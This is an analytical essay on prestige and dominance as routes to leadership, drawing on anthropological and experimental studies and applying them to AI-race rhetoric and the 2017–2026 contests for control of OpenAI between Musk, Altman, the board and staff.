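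The villages differed in how much help high-status men received. In the first, these men also named more helpers of their own, so they both gave and received more. In the second, they named fewer. Von Rueden and colleagues mention that influential men may need to be generous to keep their supporters, and that other men may seek them out because helping a respected man improves one's own standing. The data give the second idea some support, since a man's status tended to rise over the years if he cooperated with high-status men. High status did not reinforce itself and, if anything, drifted back toward the average.

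The researchers suggest that this kind of cooperation helps keep Tsimane villages fairly equal, because low-status men can gain status by working with men who have more. They expect this effect to be weaker where the wealthy cooperate less with everyone else, which is one reason to be careful about applying the result to rich societies.

The Tsimane study is stronger than the Colombian one in that it follows real help over time. But it covers only men, and it combines respect and influence into one score. A feared man and an admired man could both rank high in village debates, so the study can't be used to compare dominance and prestige. It does support the narrower claim that men with status in a small village, where everyone can see who helps, are somewhat more likely to help others.

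### When generosity pays for a leader

Being seen to help may matter because other people copy it. Henrich and colleagues built their "Big Man" model to work out when such copying makes a generous leader better off. They left out punishment, reputation and repeated dealings to isolate the effect of copying. In the model, a leader and a group of followers face a task such as a turtle hunt. The leader first chooses whether to help. Each follower then copies the leader with probability p and otherwise does what they learned in childhood. Everyone shares the proceeds equally, including those who did nothing.

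A simplified example with a group of 10 members shows the leader's incentive. Anyone who contributes pays 1, and each contribution creates 3, which all 10 share equally. A contributor gets back only 0.3 from their own contribution, so each member saves 0.7 by holding back. But the group does best when all 10 contribute, and each member then receives 3 and comes out 2 ahead.

The leader is in a different position from the followers, because the leader's choice affects theirs. A leader who contributes can expect 9p more contributions from the nine followers than a leader who holds back. Contributing pays if the leader's share of all this exceeds the cost:

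3(1 + 9p)/10 > 1

This holds when p is above 7/27 (about 0.26). The next table gives the leader's average result from contributing, assuming that followers who do not copy contribute nothing.

| Probability that a follower copies | Expected contributions | Leader's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | −0.43 |
| 0.26 | 3.3 | About 0 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | +0.65 |
| 1 | 10 | +2.00 |

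The example agrees with the condition that Henrich and colleagues derive for groups of more than about 50, in which natural selection favors more cooperative leaders when bp > c − b/n, where b is the benefit a contribution creates, c is its cost and n is the size of the group. With the numbers above, the example's condition becomes 0.9 × 3p > 1 − 0.3. The two differ only by the factor of 0.9, the share of members who are followers (nine of ten), which approaches 1 as the group grows. The example is a simplification because it concerns one leader making one decision, while the original model follows how genes and learned habits spread over generations.

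Copying is never in a follower's immediate interest, because a follower who contributes is always 0.7 worse off than one who holds back. The model relies on the same indiscriminate copying that leads a young hunter to eat carrots. Henrich and colleagues also find that if followers copy only temporarily, out of fear or politeness, cooperation hardly spreads in groups of more than a few people.

### Gold stars

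Henrich and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some support to the idea that prestige makes people generous when others may follow. Players took a trivia quiz, and some received gold stars, ribbons and applause. They believed the awards reflected their scores, but the experimenters had based them on an arbitrary feature of the answer forms. The players then met in pairs, one with a star and one without. The first player chose whether to cooperate at a cost or hold back, and the second saw that choice before making the same decision.

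When starred players went first, they cooperated 55 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for players without stars in the same position. Their partners copied them 45 percent of the time, while starred players copied a partner without a star only 30 percent of the time. Pairs in which the starred player went first earned 80 percent more in total. But when starred players went second and could no longer influence anyone, they cooperated only 13 percent of the time, less than players without stars did in either position.

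Because the awards were arbitrary, this is evidence of a position effect. Even a little prestige changed how people behaved, and the direction of the change depended on whether they had someone to lead. Part of the drop to 13 percent may be retaliation, because partners without stars had usually held back when they went first. Still, the result counts against the idea that prestige makes people generous in general.

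### Large groups and forced contributions

The example does not explain why natural selection is predicted to favor generous leaders only in fairly small groups. With 100 members and the same losses and gains from contributing, the leader needs p to be above about 0.33, only a little higher than before. The problem is that most people who inherit the tendency to be generous will be followers. If it sometimes makes them contribute too, they lose by it and inspire nobody. In a group of 100, even a 20 percent chance of this greatly narrows the conditions under which the tendency can spread. A Melanesian Big Man's main following rarely exceeded 80 people, so the prediction matters for anyone who runs a large company. Henrich and colleagues add that broadcasting and writing may keep p high in large groups. That would help the leader's influence, but followers who contribute would still lose by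 it.

They also note that the model has no rival leaders competing for followers, no way for a generous leader to attract a larger group, and no punishment of people who hold back. Competition would probably make leaders more generous, since followers could choose among them.

Suppose instead that the leader rules by fear and can force all nine followers to contribute without contributing anything. The contributions create 27, and the leader's share is 2.7. A leader whom everyone copies voluntarily has to contribute as well and ends up with 2. Coercion is therefore more profitable if the leader loses less than 0.7 by keeping the followers afraid. The Colombian results suggest that leaders often lose something this way, because people take from and punish those they consider dominant when they can do so safely.

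In both cases the leader gains because the followers produce something the leader wants. Suppose the leader gets only a fraction v of the usual benefit from the followers' contributions. The condition for generosity to pay is then

3(1 + 9pv)/10 > 1

and pv has to be above about 0.26. If v falls below that level, contributing loses money even when every follower copies the leader. If v is zero, perhaps because AI systems do the followers' work, the leader pays 1, gets back 0.3 and loses 0.7 whatever the followers do. They may admire the leader as much as ever, but their admiration no longer gives the leader a material reason to share.

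## Choosing leaders under threat

Unlike the followers in Henrich and colleagues' model, who have only one leader, voters sometimes choose between a generous candidate and an intimidating one. Candidates with a reputation for aggression often beat respected opponents, even though no candidate can frighten voters in a secret ballot. Several groups of researchers think threat explains this, because people who feel threatened may want a leader whom their enemies will fear. If so, describing AI development as a race against a dangerous rival could change whom people want in charge.

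### Hard times and a lost sense of control

In *When the appeal of a dominant leader is greater than a prestige leader*, Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017) traced the preference for dominant leaders to economic uncertainty. They argued that a downturn makes people unsure of their livelihoods, which leaves them feeling that they have little control over their lives. People then try to regain control through their own efforts or by relying on something more powerful, such as a god, a government or a leader. A dominant leader seems more useful for this than a prestigious one, because people expect a dominant leader to act decisively and to put the group first even if that harms outsiders. In a pilot study, each participant read a description of one kind of leader, and those who read about the dominant leader rated that leader as clearly more decisive and self-assured.

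Kakkar and Sivanathan tested the idea in three studies. Each coefficient in the table is the change in the outcome for a one-unit rise in economic hardship. Each p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if hardship made no difference.

| Participants | Measure of hardship | Measure of preference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 Americans in 46 states, in October 2016 | Poverty, unemployment and empty housing in the participant's zip code | Vote for Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton or neither | Trump over Clinton: 4.51 (p = 0.021). Neither over Clinton: 4.27 (p = 0.008) |
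| 1,403 Americans in 50 states | The same | Traits wanted in a local leader | Dominance: 1.02 (p = 0.035). Prestige: −0.87 (p = 0.016) |
| 138,323 people in 69 countries, from 1994 onward | Change in national unemployment | Approval of a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections | 0.01 (p < 0.001) |

The first study relied on ratings from a separate group of participants, who scored Trump higher than Clinton on dominance (5.51 against 4.71 out of 7) and lower on prestige (3.54 against 4.68). The coefficients suggest that the hardship index averages three rates expressed as proportions. If so, a rise of ten percentage points multiplied the odds of preferring Trump to Clinton by about 1.6, and the odds of preferring neither candidate to Clinton by about 1.5. This fits the theory poorly, because people in poorer areas were less inclined to vote for Clinton, but hardship hardly affected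 whether they preferred Trump or neither candidate.

The second study avoids this problem because its questions were about traits and named no candidates. The effect was small, though. On the same assumption, ten more percentage points of hardship were associated with wanting a leader about a tenth of a point more dominant on a seven-point scale.

The third study also tested the proposed mechanism, a lost sense of control. Respondents rated how much control they had over their lives, and those in countries with rising unemployment felt they had less. But the indirect effect of unemployment on support for a strong leader, through lost control, was only 0.0002 out of a total effect of about 0.01, or roughly 2 percent of an already tiny effect. The indirect effect was stronger among people who were proud of their nationality. In a supplementary experiment, Kakkar and Sivanathan manipulated people's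 sense of control and again found support for the mechanism. Feeling powerless may well make a strong leader attractive, but it explains little of the effect found in the surveys.

They expect the same reaction to war and terrorism, but not to random disasters such as earthquakes, which no leader could have foreseen. By this reasoning, a rival's progress in AI would provoke the same reaction as war, since people can believe that a determined leader would do something about it.

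### Do threatened people want experts too?

Other researchers have challenged most of this. Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi (2021) reanalyzed the data in *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?* More liberal participants rated Trump as more dominant (a correlation of 0.57) and less prestigious (−0.56), and Clinton as less dominant (−0.45) and more prestigious (0.44). Apparently, many of Trump's supporters saw themselves as voting for someone they admired, while their opponents saw him as a bully.

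Dominance and prestige are hard to apply to elections, partly because the distinction comes from small groups in which everyone knows everyone. It also concerns how people treat members of their own group, whereas a politician who threatens a foreign country frightens people there and may earn respect at home. Jiménez and colleagues point out that Catalans who favored independence saw the 2017 referendum as democracy at work, while defenders of Spanish unity called it a coup. Much of what researchers call a preference for dominant leaders may be respect for people who are dangerous to outsiders.

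Jiménez and colleagues also found that hardship added little to the prediction of votes. Their statistical model accounted for 22.2 percent of the variation without the hardship index and 22.7 percent with it. Political ideology was a far better predictor. They take this to contradict Kakkar and Sivanathan's claim that hardship predicted a preference for Trump "over and above" partisanship. But that phrase normally means only that hardship still has some effect once partisanship is held constant, and this weaker claim still holds, although hardship adds only half a percentage point.

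Finally, Jiménez and colleagues returned to the international survey with better measures of threat, based on what 52,325 people in 54 countries said about their own lives. They measured preference for prestige by whether people approved of having experts make decisions instead of the government. People who had gone hungry, lacked medicine, or worried about losing a job or about war were more favorable to both a strong leader and rule by experts. Feeling a lack of control did not reliably predict either preference. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that threatened people may want more leadership of any kind.

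In the full models, however, all eight coefficients for economic worries and fear of conflict are identical to two decimal places for strong leaders and for experts. Either the published figures contain a mistake, or the two questions mostly measure the same thing, perhaps dissatisfaction with the existing government. A panel of experts is also a poor stand-in for an admired leader. The reanalysis shows that the economic explanation is weak, but it doesn't settle whether threat favors dominance in particular. An experiment that assigns people to threatening or peaceful conditions can test that more directly.

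### Imagined wars and a real one

*Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders* (Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 5,008 people in 25 countries. The researchers randomly assigned participants to imagine that their country was at war, that it was at peace with friendly neighbors, or merely that they were about to elect a leader. Participants then chose which face they would prefer as leader in each of ten pairs. Each pair showed two versions of the same photograph, one altered to look more dominant and the other less dominant.

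| Imagined situation | Chance of choosing the more dominant face |
|---|---|
| War | 54% |
| An election, with no further details | 46% |
| Peace | 42% |

The difference between war and peace was statistically significant in 19 countries. In Chile, Denmark, Germany and Singapore it went in the same direction but could have been due to chance, and in Nigeria and Russia there was no sign of it. Most of the samples were students or other easily recruited volunteers, and the researchers did not preregister the analysis, so they had not committed in advance to one way of testing the idea. Still, a result found in so many countries is unlikely to be peculiar to American politics.

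The participants also rated how much they wanted various traits in a leader, on a scale from 0 to 1. War raised the rating for dominance by 0.04, lowered the rating for warmth by 0.02 to 0.03, and left competence unchanged. Laustsen and colleagues treat warmth and competence as signs of prestige, so these results count against the suggestion that threat increases the appeal of every kind of leader. The competence result is weaker evidence, because participants already rated competence at 0.93 on average, which left it little room to rise.

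People's general outlook mattered about as much as the imagined war. As a sign of seeing the world as dangerous, the researchers used a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers respect for authority and tradition and support for harsh punishment. The most authoritarian participants were 14 percentage points more likely than the least authoritarian to choose the dominant face. Voters therefore already differ in whether they want a forceful leader before a threat appears.

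Asking people in Copenhagen or Seoul to imagine a war is a weak substitute for studying people who are living through one. In *What traits do citizens value in leaders during war?*, Laustsen, Mazepus and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,081 Ukrainians about two weeks after Russia's invasion in 2022 and reached 811 of them again in April. Half of the experiment's participants described the leader they wanted "right now", and the others imagined that peace had returned and described the leader they would want then.

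People thinking about the present wanted slightly more dominance in a leader than people imagining peace, a difference of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the peace group answered again in April, this time about the current war, their preference for dominance had risen by 0.048 and their preference for warmth had fallen by 0.058. The direction matches that of the 25-country experiment. But even people thinking about the war rated dominance at only 0.53, well below competence at 0.89 and warmth at 0.70. Laustsen and colleagues also cite experiments by Hasty and Maner in which people preferred prestigious leaders whatever the circumstances. Threat seems to narrow the gap between prestige and dominance, but there is little reason to think it usually puts dominance ahead.

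In the Ukrainian survey, people whose anger, hostility and disgust grew between March and April came to want more dominance in a leader, while changes in fear made no measurable difference. This fits better with angry citizens looking for someone who will hurt the enemy than with anxious citizens looking for protection. However, the angrier respondents also came to want more warmth and competence, perhaps because Ukraine needed allies.

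### Generosity to one's own group and to outsiders

The surveys measure which traits people want, but not how a person gains a reputation for them. Nir Halevy, Eileen Chou, Taya Cohen and Robert Livingston (2012) studied this by putting participants in groups and letting them keep an initial sum of money or give some of it up for others. According to Roberto's *Nice Guys Finish Last* (2012), the sum was ten game chips worth $20 in total. Group members then judged one another's prestige and dominance.

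Across three experiments, the researchers changed what a generous person could do:

| Options besides keeping the money | Comparison | Prestige | Perceived dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help one's own group, which always harms another group | Contributing instead of keeping the money | Higher | Lower |
| Help one's own group with or without harming the other | Helping by harming outsiders instead of helping harmlessly | Lower | Higher |
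| Help one's own group only, or both groups | Sharing with both groups instead of only one's own | Lower | Lower |

In the first experiment, people who gave up money for their group gained respect even though every contribution hurt outsiders. They also seemed less dominant than people who kept theirs. Group members apparently cared about the sacrifice and excused the harm because there was no other way to help. When a harmless option was available, they had less respect for people who chose the harmful one but saw them as more dominant. So harming outsiders lowers a person's prestige when it looks unnecessary, but may not when the group believes it has no alternative.

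The third result matters most for what a winner would share. People who gave to both groups received less respect than people who gave only to their own. It doesn't follow that they ranked below people who kept everything, because the researchers compared them with people who shared inside the group. Mays (2011), writing for Stanford's business school, may therefore go too far in describing universal generosity as the worst choice for a person's status.

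The penalty also has more than one possible explanation. If giving to both groups left less for each member of the giver's own group, people may have thought less of the giver because they received less. Or they may have taken generosity toward the other group as a lack of loyalty. Because the outsiders belonged to a competing group, the experiment is better evidence about sharing with an opponent than about charity. Someone who gives to a rival may earn less respect than someone who gives to distant strangers in need.

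Some work with children does not have this problem. *Sharing for the common good* summarizes a study in which Sabato and Kogut let fourth and sixth graders share chocolate coins with a child from their own class or from another one. Children with higher status shared more than others did with classmates, but neither more nor less with children from another class. The Colombian players who favored their admirers behaved similarly. Prestige may therefore reward and accompany generosity to one's own group without doing much for humanity as a whole.

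Rules seem to work in a similar way to money. In *Rebels with a cause?* (van Kleef, Wanders and colleagues, 2023), people judged someone who broke a university's dress code at a graduation ceremony but followed their fraternity's or sorority's. They supported this person as a leader more than someone who did the reverse, because the person who broke the university's code seemed prestigious as well as dominant. In a later study, people who broke an organization's rules received more leadership tasks from their team when the team's own rules required the violation than when they could have obeyed both sets of rules. An AI executive who ignored an outside rule for the company's sake might similarly gain respect inside the company, if staff thought it was necessary.

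Halevy and colleagues also found that group members were more likely to choose dominant people than prestigious ones to represent them in a mock competition against another group. The dominant people had earned that reputation by keeping their money or by harming outsiders needlessly. Halevy told Mays that people want respected and admired members to lead them in times of peace, so Kellogg Insight's *Nice Guys Finish Last* (2011) is too broad in concluding that altruism seldom brings leadership.

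A representative deals mainly with the other side, so when group members choose someone who has just refused to share with them, they may hope the selfishness will be directed there. Laustsen and colleagues mention that a dominant leader might also keep their own side in line by punishing people who don't contribute. Either way, the group is taking a risk. The preference is a selection effect, since competition between groups favored people who had already shown that they give less. How such representatives would use the prize if they won it is a separate question.

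### Who does the choosing in an AI race

Governments already describe AI as a competition. In July 2025 the White House published its AI policy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", whose introduction describes the United States as racing for global dominance in AI. (Dominance here means a lead over other countries.) Like the threat conditions in these experiments, this language sets one's own country against a rival and implies that one side must lose.

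An AI race only partly resembles the threats in these studies. Participants thought about war, unemployment or a small game, and none were asked about a technological race. War shifted the preference for dominant leaders by at most about 5 percent of the scale, even among Ukrainians living through one. An AI race, which involves no fighting, would presumably have a smaller effect. The Ukrainian results also suggest that race language matters more if it makes people angry at a rival country than if it makes them nervous about AI. Job losses from AI could instead affect the preference through economic threat, but the evidence for that is weaker.

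Voters do not choose who runs an AI company, however the language of a race affects them. Founders often start in charge, and directors and large investors decide whether they stay. Voters affect the companies indirectly, by electing governments that write the rules and award contracts. A government elected for its toughness might favor companies that promise to beat a foreign rival. But the leader-preference studies cover only the first of several steps in that process, voters' preference for tough leaders.

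A company board is more like the small groups in Halevy and colleagues' experiments than like an electorate. Directors who see another company as the enemy may want a tough negotiator, as those groups did, and may overlook how that person treats colleagues. Unlike the participants, though, directors usually know the candidates' records. They can also choose one person to negotiate and another to run the company, and they have far more at stake than the participants' $20 each.

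People who prefer dominant leaders under threat might still choose badly. Laustsen and colleagues found little evidence that dominant leaders perform better in modern conflicts, and they suggest that the preference may have suited short fights between small bands better than long wars between states. An AI race resembles a long war more than a short fight. Rivalry may also change leaders already in office, but these experiments only measured whom people would choose as leaders.

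People who would benefit from a sense of threat have a reason to create one. Laustsen and colleagues raise the possibility that dominant politicians stir up hostility toward another group and then offer themselves as the solution. The head of an AI company could do something similar by persuading directors, staff or officials that a rival must be beaten whatever the consequences. Presenting each aggressive move as a response to the rival's would help. *When is retaliation respected?*, by Benard and Doan, reports survey experiments in which people gave more status for retaliating against another group than for personal revenge, but gave no such credit for starting the aggression. If two companies or countries each believe the other started the race, both could reward their leaders for escalating it.

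It also matters whether people think they can benefit only at the rival's expense. Participants in research by Halevy and colleagues respected people who harmed outsiders when that was the only way to help the group, and respected them less when a harmless way was available. If AI can cure diseases and raise incomes in several countries at once, leaders have harmless ways to help their own side, and a leader who ignored them should lose some respect. A leader who convinced followers that only one side could benefit might avoid that loss.

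## The contests for control of OpenAI, 2017 to 2026

Founders, directors, staff and investors have fought over who should run OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Billions of dollars have been at stake, whereas the experiments on leadership asked people to choose between strangers for small sums or in imagined wars. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its founders included Elon Musk, who supplied most of the early money; Sam Altman, now chief executive; Greg Brockman, now president; and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who became chief scientist. They wanted to benefit humanity by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do.

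In 2017 and 2018 the founders disagreed about how much control Musk should have. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, who returned five days later. Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 and lost at trial in May 2026.

The lawsuit made private messages public and put the main figures under oath, so outsiders know more about these contests than about most company disputes. But the evidence is partisan. Most of the early emails come from a redacted selection that OpenAI (2024) published while Musk was suing it. The witnesses in 2026 were recalling conversations from almost nine years earlier, and several stood to gain or lose fortunes depending on the result. The record is good enough to classify what people did, such as making a threat or a promise, but not to determine what kind of people they are.

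### Money and researchers, 2017 to 2018

In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that powerful ideas came from top people and that large computer clusters mattered less. By June 2017 he was writing that 95 percent of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. Those experiments required more computing power than donations were likely to cover. OpenAI had 55 employees that July, and Sutskever described funding as the biggest thing outside its direct control.

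The researchers therefore needed money. Musk was their largest donor, and his name impressed other donors. He needed the researchers because few people could do the work, and they could go elsewhere.

In September 2017, the founders negotiated over who would control a for-profit company, which could raise more money than a charity. Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, reported that Musk was fairly firm about owning 50 to 60 percent. OpenAI says he also insisted on being chief executive. In an email, Musk proposed that he appoint four directors and that Altman, Brockman and Sutskever hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 members.

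Musk's four seats would have been a majority on a board of seven, half of a board of eight and a quarter of a board of 16, so one extra director would have ended his majority. But the same proposal required all but one of the existing directors to approve each new director. Once Musk had filled his four seats, any two of his appointees could have stopped the board from growing.

Both sides defended their view of this plan in court. Musk argued that initial control made sense for the person "providing almost all the money", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. Ortutay (2026), in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*, reports that he compared the plan with Tesla, where his early majority stake has shrunk to about 15 percent. OpenAI answers that nothing guaranteed his control would shrink in the same way. Altman testified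 that Musk would not sign a contract to give up control later, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also recalled that when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk suggested it might pass to his children. The email partly supports each account, because Musk described the control as temporary but the terms would have allowed him to keep it.

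On September 20, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had nearly accepted and then changed their minds. They were so eager to work with Musk that they offered to give up equity and make themselves easy to fire, but they would not accept a structure that let him become a dictator over AGI if he chose to. They had kept quiet until then because they feared harming the relationship, losing the two men's respect, or losing them as partners. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why he cared so much about the title of chief executive and whether AGI was really his main motive.

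Musk answered nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he would be a fool paying for them to create a startup. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

Withheld funding is hard to classify. OpenAI had few other donors as large as Musk, so its other leaders had reason to fear losing his money, which points to dominance. But a donor may also withhold money because he has lost trust in the recipients, which is Musk's explanation. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), Musk gave a total of $38 million, although OpenAI had announced in 2015 that he would eventually give as much as $1 billion. Musk told the jury that he had also contributed ideas and his reputation, and that OpenAI would not exist without him. Altman agreed that Musk had been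 a critical contributor.

Brockman, whom Musk was suing, testified to something closer to plain intimidation. In The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*, he recalls a 2017 meeting where the others refused Musk absolute control and he thought Musk was about to hit him. According to LBC, Musk instead picked up a painting, said he would withhold new funding until they settled matters, and left.

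Musk's technical reputation counted against him. Bloomberg's *Brockman Says Musk’s Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI* (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that Musk called a forerunner of ChatGPT "stupid", and that this made the co-founders doubt he had the patience to run the company. They still respected Musk for other things, but they were AI experts and could judge his grasp of the field for themselves.

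Musk next suggested folding OpenAI into Tesla, which could immediately provide a billion-dollar budget. OpenAI's staff did not want to work there. In January 2018 Musk warned that unless things changed, he would cut his involvement to almost nothing and publicly reduce his association with OpenAI. This was a threat to withdraw prestige as well as money. In reply, Brockman appealed to a different kind of prestige, citing the team's results, its reputation for talent and its "moral high ground".

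Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft became its main backer. The researchers had kept their independence from one rich supporter by finding another that would accept less formal control. From Musk's side, the others had turned down a for-profit company under him and then built one without him. OpenAI says it later offered him equity, which he declined.

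### Five days in November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Former directors later testified that the board acted because of a pattern of behavior involving honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. Sutskever, then a director, had spent a year collecting evidence and produced a 52-page document, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, the former technology chief, accused Altman of telling one person one thing and another the opposite.

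Altman told the jury that he believed he was completely trustworthy. If the complaints are accurate, some people deferred to him because they had false information. That fits neither dominance nor prestige well, because the deference looks voluntary but people might have withheld it had they known more.

The directors could fire Altman without anyone's permission, but they needed people to run the company afterwards. According to DeepLearning.AI's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain the decision or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit. Microsoft had invested $13 billion and wanted continued access to the technology. Fortune (2023) reported that the venture investors had considered suing but had limited leverage and no control.

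Late on Sunday, November 19, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. By Monday most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter demanding that the board bring Altman back and resign. The signers said they might otherwise follow him to Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI employees | About 770 |
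| Signatures in an early report | More than 500 (65%) |
| Signatures in a later report | More than 700 (91%) |
| Company's value in the April 2023 share sale | $29 billion |
| Company's value in the share sale planned for December | $86 billion |
| Estimated cost to Microsoft of paying staff for their equity | $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's |

Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* gives the first count, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* gives the second. Siegler describes the texts, disclosed in Musk's lawsuit, in which OpenAI's chief operating officer estimated the cost of the equity.

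One reading is that the staff freely supported a leader they valued. In their letter, employees wrote that the directors lacked competence, judgment and care for the mission. Salesforce's chief executive publicly offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, according to a separate Fortune (2023) report, so people who just wanted a secure job did not need Altman back. Brockman had quit in protest on the day of the dismissal, before any letter or offer from Microsoft. His resignation is better evidence of support than a signature three days later. After Altman's return, OpenAI announced that it had lost no employees.

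The staff may instead have been protecting their money or yielding to pressure. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at three times the value set in April. They had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) judged that the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman. Dividing the $25 billion by the number of employees gives an average holding of about $32 million, though some people must have held far more than others.

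Two outlets summarized Business Insider's later interviews with employees. In DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, one employee says that Altman "is not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake, and a former employee says the threat to leave was a bluff. Wccftech reports that some staff felt pressured to sign the letter, that Microsoft's offer was only verbal, and that one employee doubted Microsoft would pay for the equity they would lose.

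Colleagues could also see who had signed. Once 700 of 770 people had signed, the other 70 were easy to identify, and if Altman returned they would be working for someone they had declined to support. That gave people a reason to sign even if nobody threatened them. The first hundred signatures are therefore better evidence of what people thought than the last hundred, and a secret ballot would have been better evidence than either.

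At least two prominent signatories, Murati and Sutskever, had serious doubts about Altman. Sutskever explained that he signed because otherwise "the company would be destroyed" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*). He had voted for the dismissal because of longstanding concerns about Altman's truthfulness and management, and he supported Altman's return without claiming that those concerns had been mistaken.

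The two readings overlap, because prestige includes being valued for one's help. An employee who thought Altman a mediocre manager could still value his ability to attract investors. Those investors were free to withhold their money, and their confidence in Altman gave the staff a financial reason to want him back. So the letter may reflect investors' respect for Altman as much as employees'. Fear of losing resources also played a part, but the reports don't show Altman threatening to take anything from the staff. The letter is strong evidence that employees had leverage over the board, but much weaker evidence of how many admired Altman.

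Altman returned within five days, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. Murati and all but one of the directors who had voted against Altman later left.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and took the case to federal court that August. He accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk, who founded the rival xAI in 2023, wanted to hold back a competitor. It countersued in April 2025.

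Once Musk sued OpenAI, he could get his way by persuading a court, even if researchers, directors and investors all opposed him. OpenAI still had to reassure investors and regulators while it reorganized.

Musk also tried to buy control of OpenAI in February 2025, but its board rejected his $97.4 billion bid. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI was then discussing new investment at a valuation of up to $300 billion. The company expected to compensate its nonprofit for giving up assets, and an outside bid was likely to complicate the restructuring. The bid could therefore be both a sincere offer to the charity and an obstacle to a rival. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, promised that any reorganization would strengthen the nonprofit. When OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit received 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft received 27 percent.

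At the trial in spring 2026, Musk sought as much as $134 billion in damages payable to the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the restructuring. On May 18 a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jurors took two hours and that their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. She found substantial evidence for it and had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

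The jury answered questions only about the time limit, not the allegations themselves (The Decoder, 2026), so the result doesn't establish whether OpenAI's leaders kept their promises. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit and warned against a precedent for looting charities (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). As of December 2026, the May judgment is the latest reported ruling in the case.

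Two related suits also continue. In June 2026 another judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced a departing engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). xAI appealed in July (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In an antitrust case, Musk's company has settled with Apple but is still pursuing OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*).

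The main suit could be an act of leveling or of dominance, depending on which party is right. If Altman and Brockman took control of a charity's assets for their own benefit, then Musk, a former donor, was checking people who abused their position when he asked a court to stop them. If he mainly wanted to weaken a competitor, he was using wealth and the threat of enormous damages to force a rival's leaders out. He may have had both aims. Unlike the punishers in the Colombian fishing and farming communities, who gained nothing from leveling a dominant neighbor, Musk stood to gain a weaker competitor, even with the damages going to charity.

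### Sorting the acts

| Kind of act | 2017–2018 | 2023 | 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for control | Musk seeks most of the shares, four of seven board seats and the post of chief executive | The board dismisses Altman, and the staff tell the board to resign | Musk bids $97.4 billion and asks a court to remove Altman and Brockman |
| Pressure through money | Musk suspends funding | The purchase of staff shares depends on Altman's return | Musk seeks up to $134 billion for the nonprofit |
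| Threat to leave or sue | Musk threatens to withdraw publicly | Executives and staff threaten to quit, and investors consider suing | Musk sues, and OpenAI countersues |
| Promise | Musk says his control will shrink | Microsoft offers jobs to all staff | OpenAI says the nonprofit will emerge stronger |
| Staff support | Staff do not want to join Tesla | More than 700 sign for Altman | Twelve former employees criticize OpenAI in a court brief |
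| Technical reputation | Co-founders doubt Musk's knowledge of AI | Other companies try to hire the researchers | Little direct role |

Most of these acts are bargaining, in which one side threatens to withdraw something the other needs. Very few rest on fear alone or respect alone. Musk's threat to withdraw his money weakened once Microsoft could replace it, and the board's legal authority gave it little power without a staff. The side that kept the researchers won each of the first two contests, and it did not need their admiration to win.

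Promises mattered because the power at stake would be hard to take back. Brockman and Sutskever respected Musk and might have given him control voluntarily, but they held back because their consent would no longer matter once he had it. Rank that begins as prestige can stop being prestige when followers can no longer withdraw their consent, even if the leader threatens nobody.

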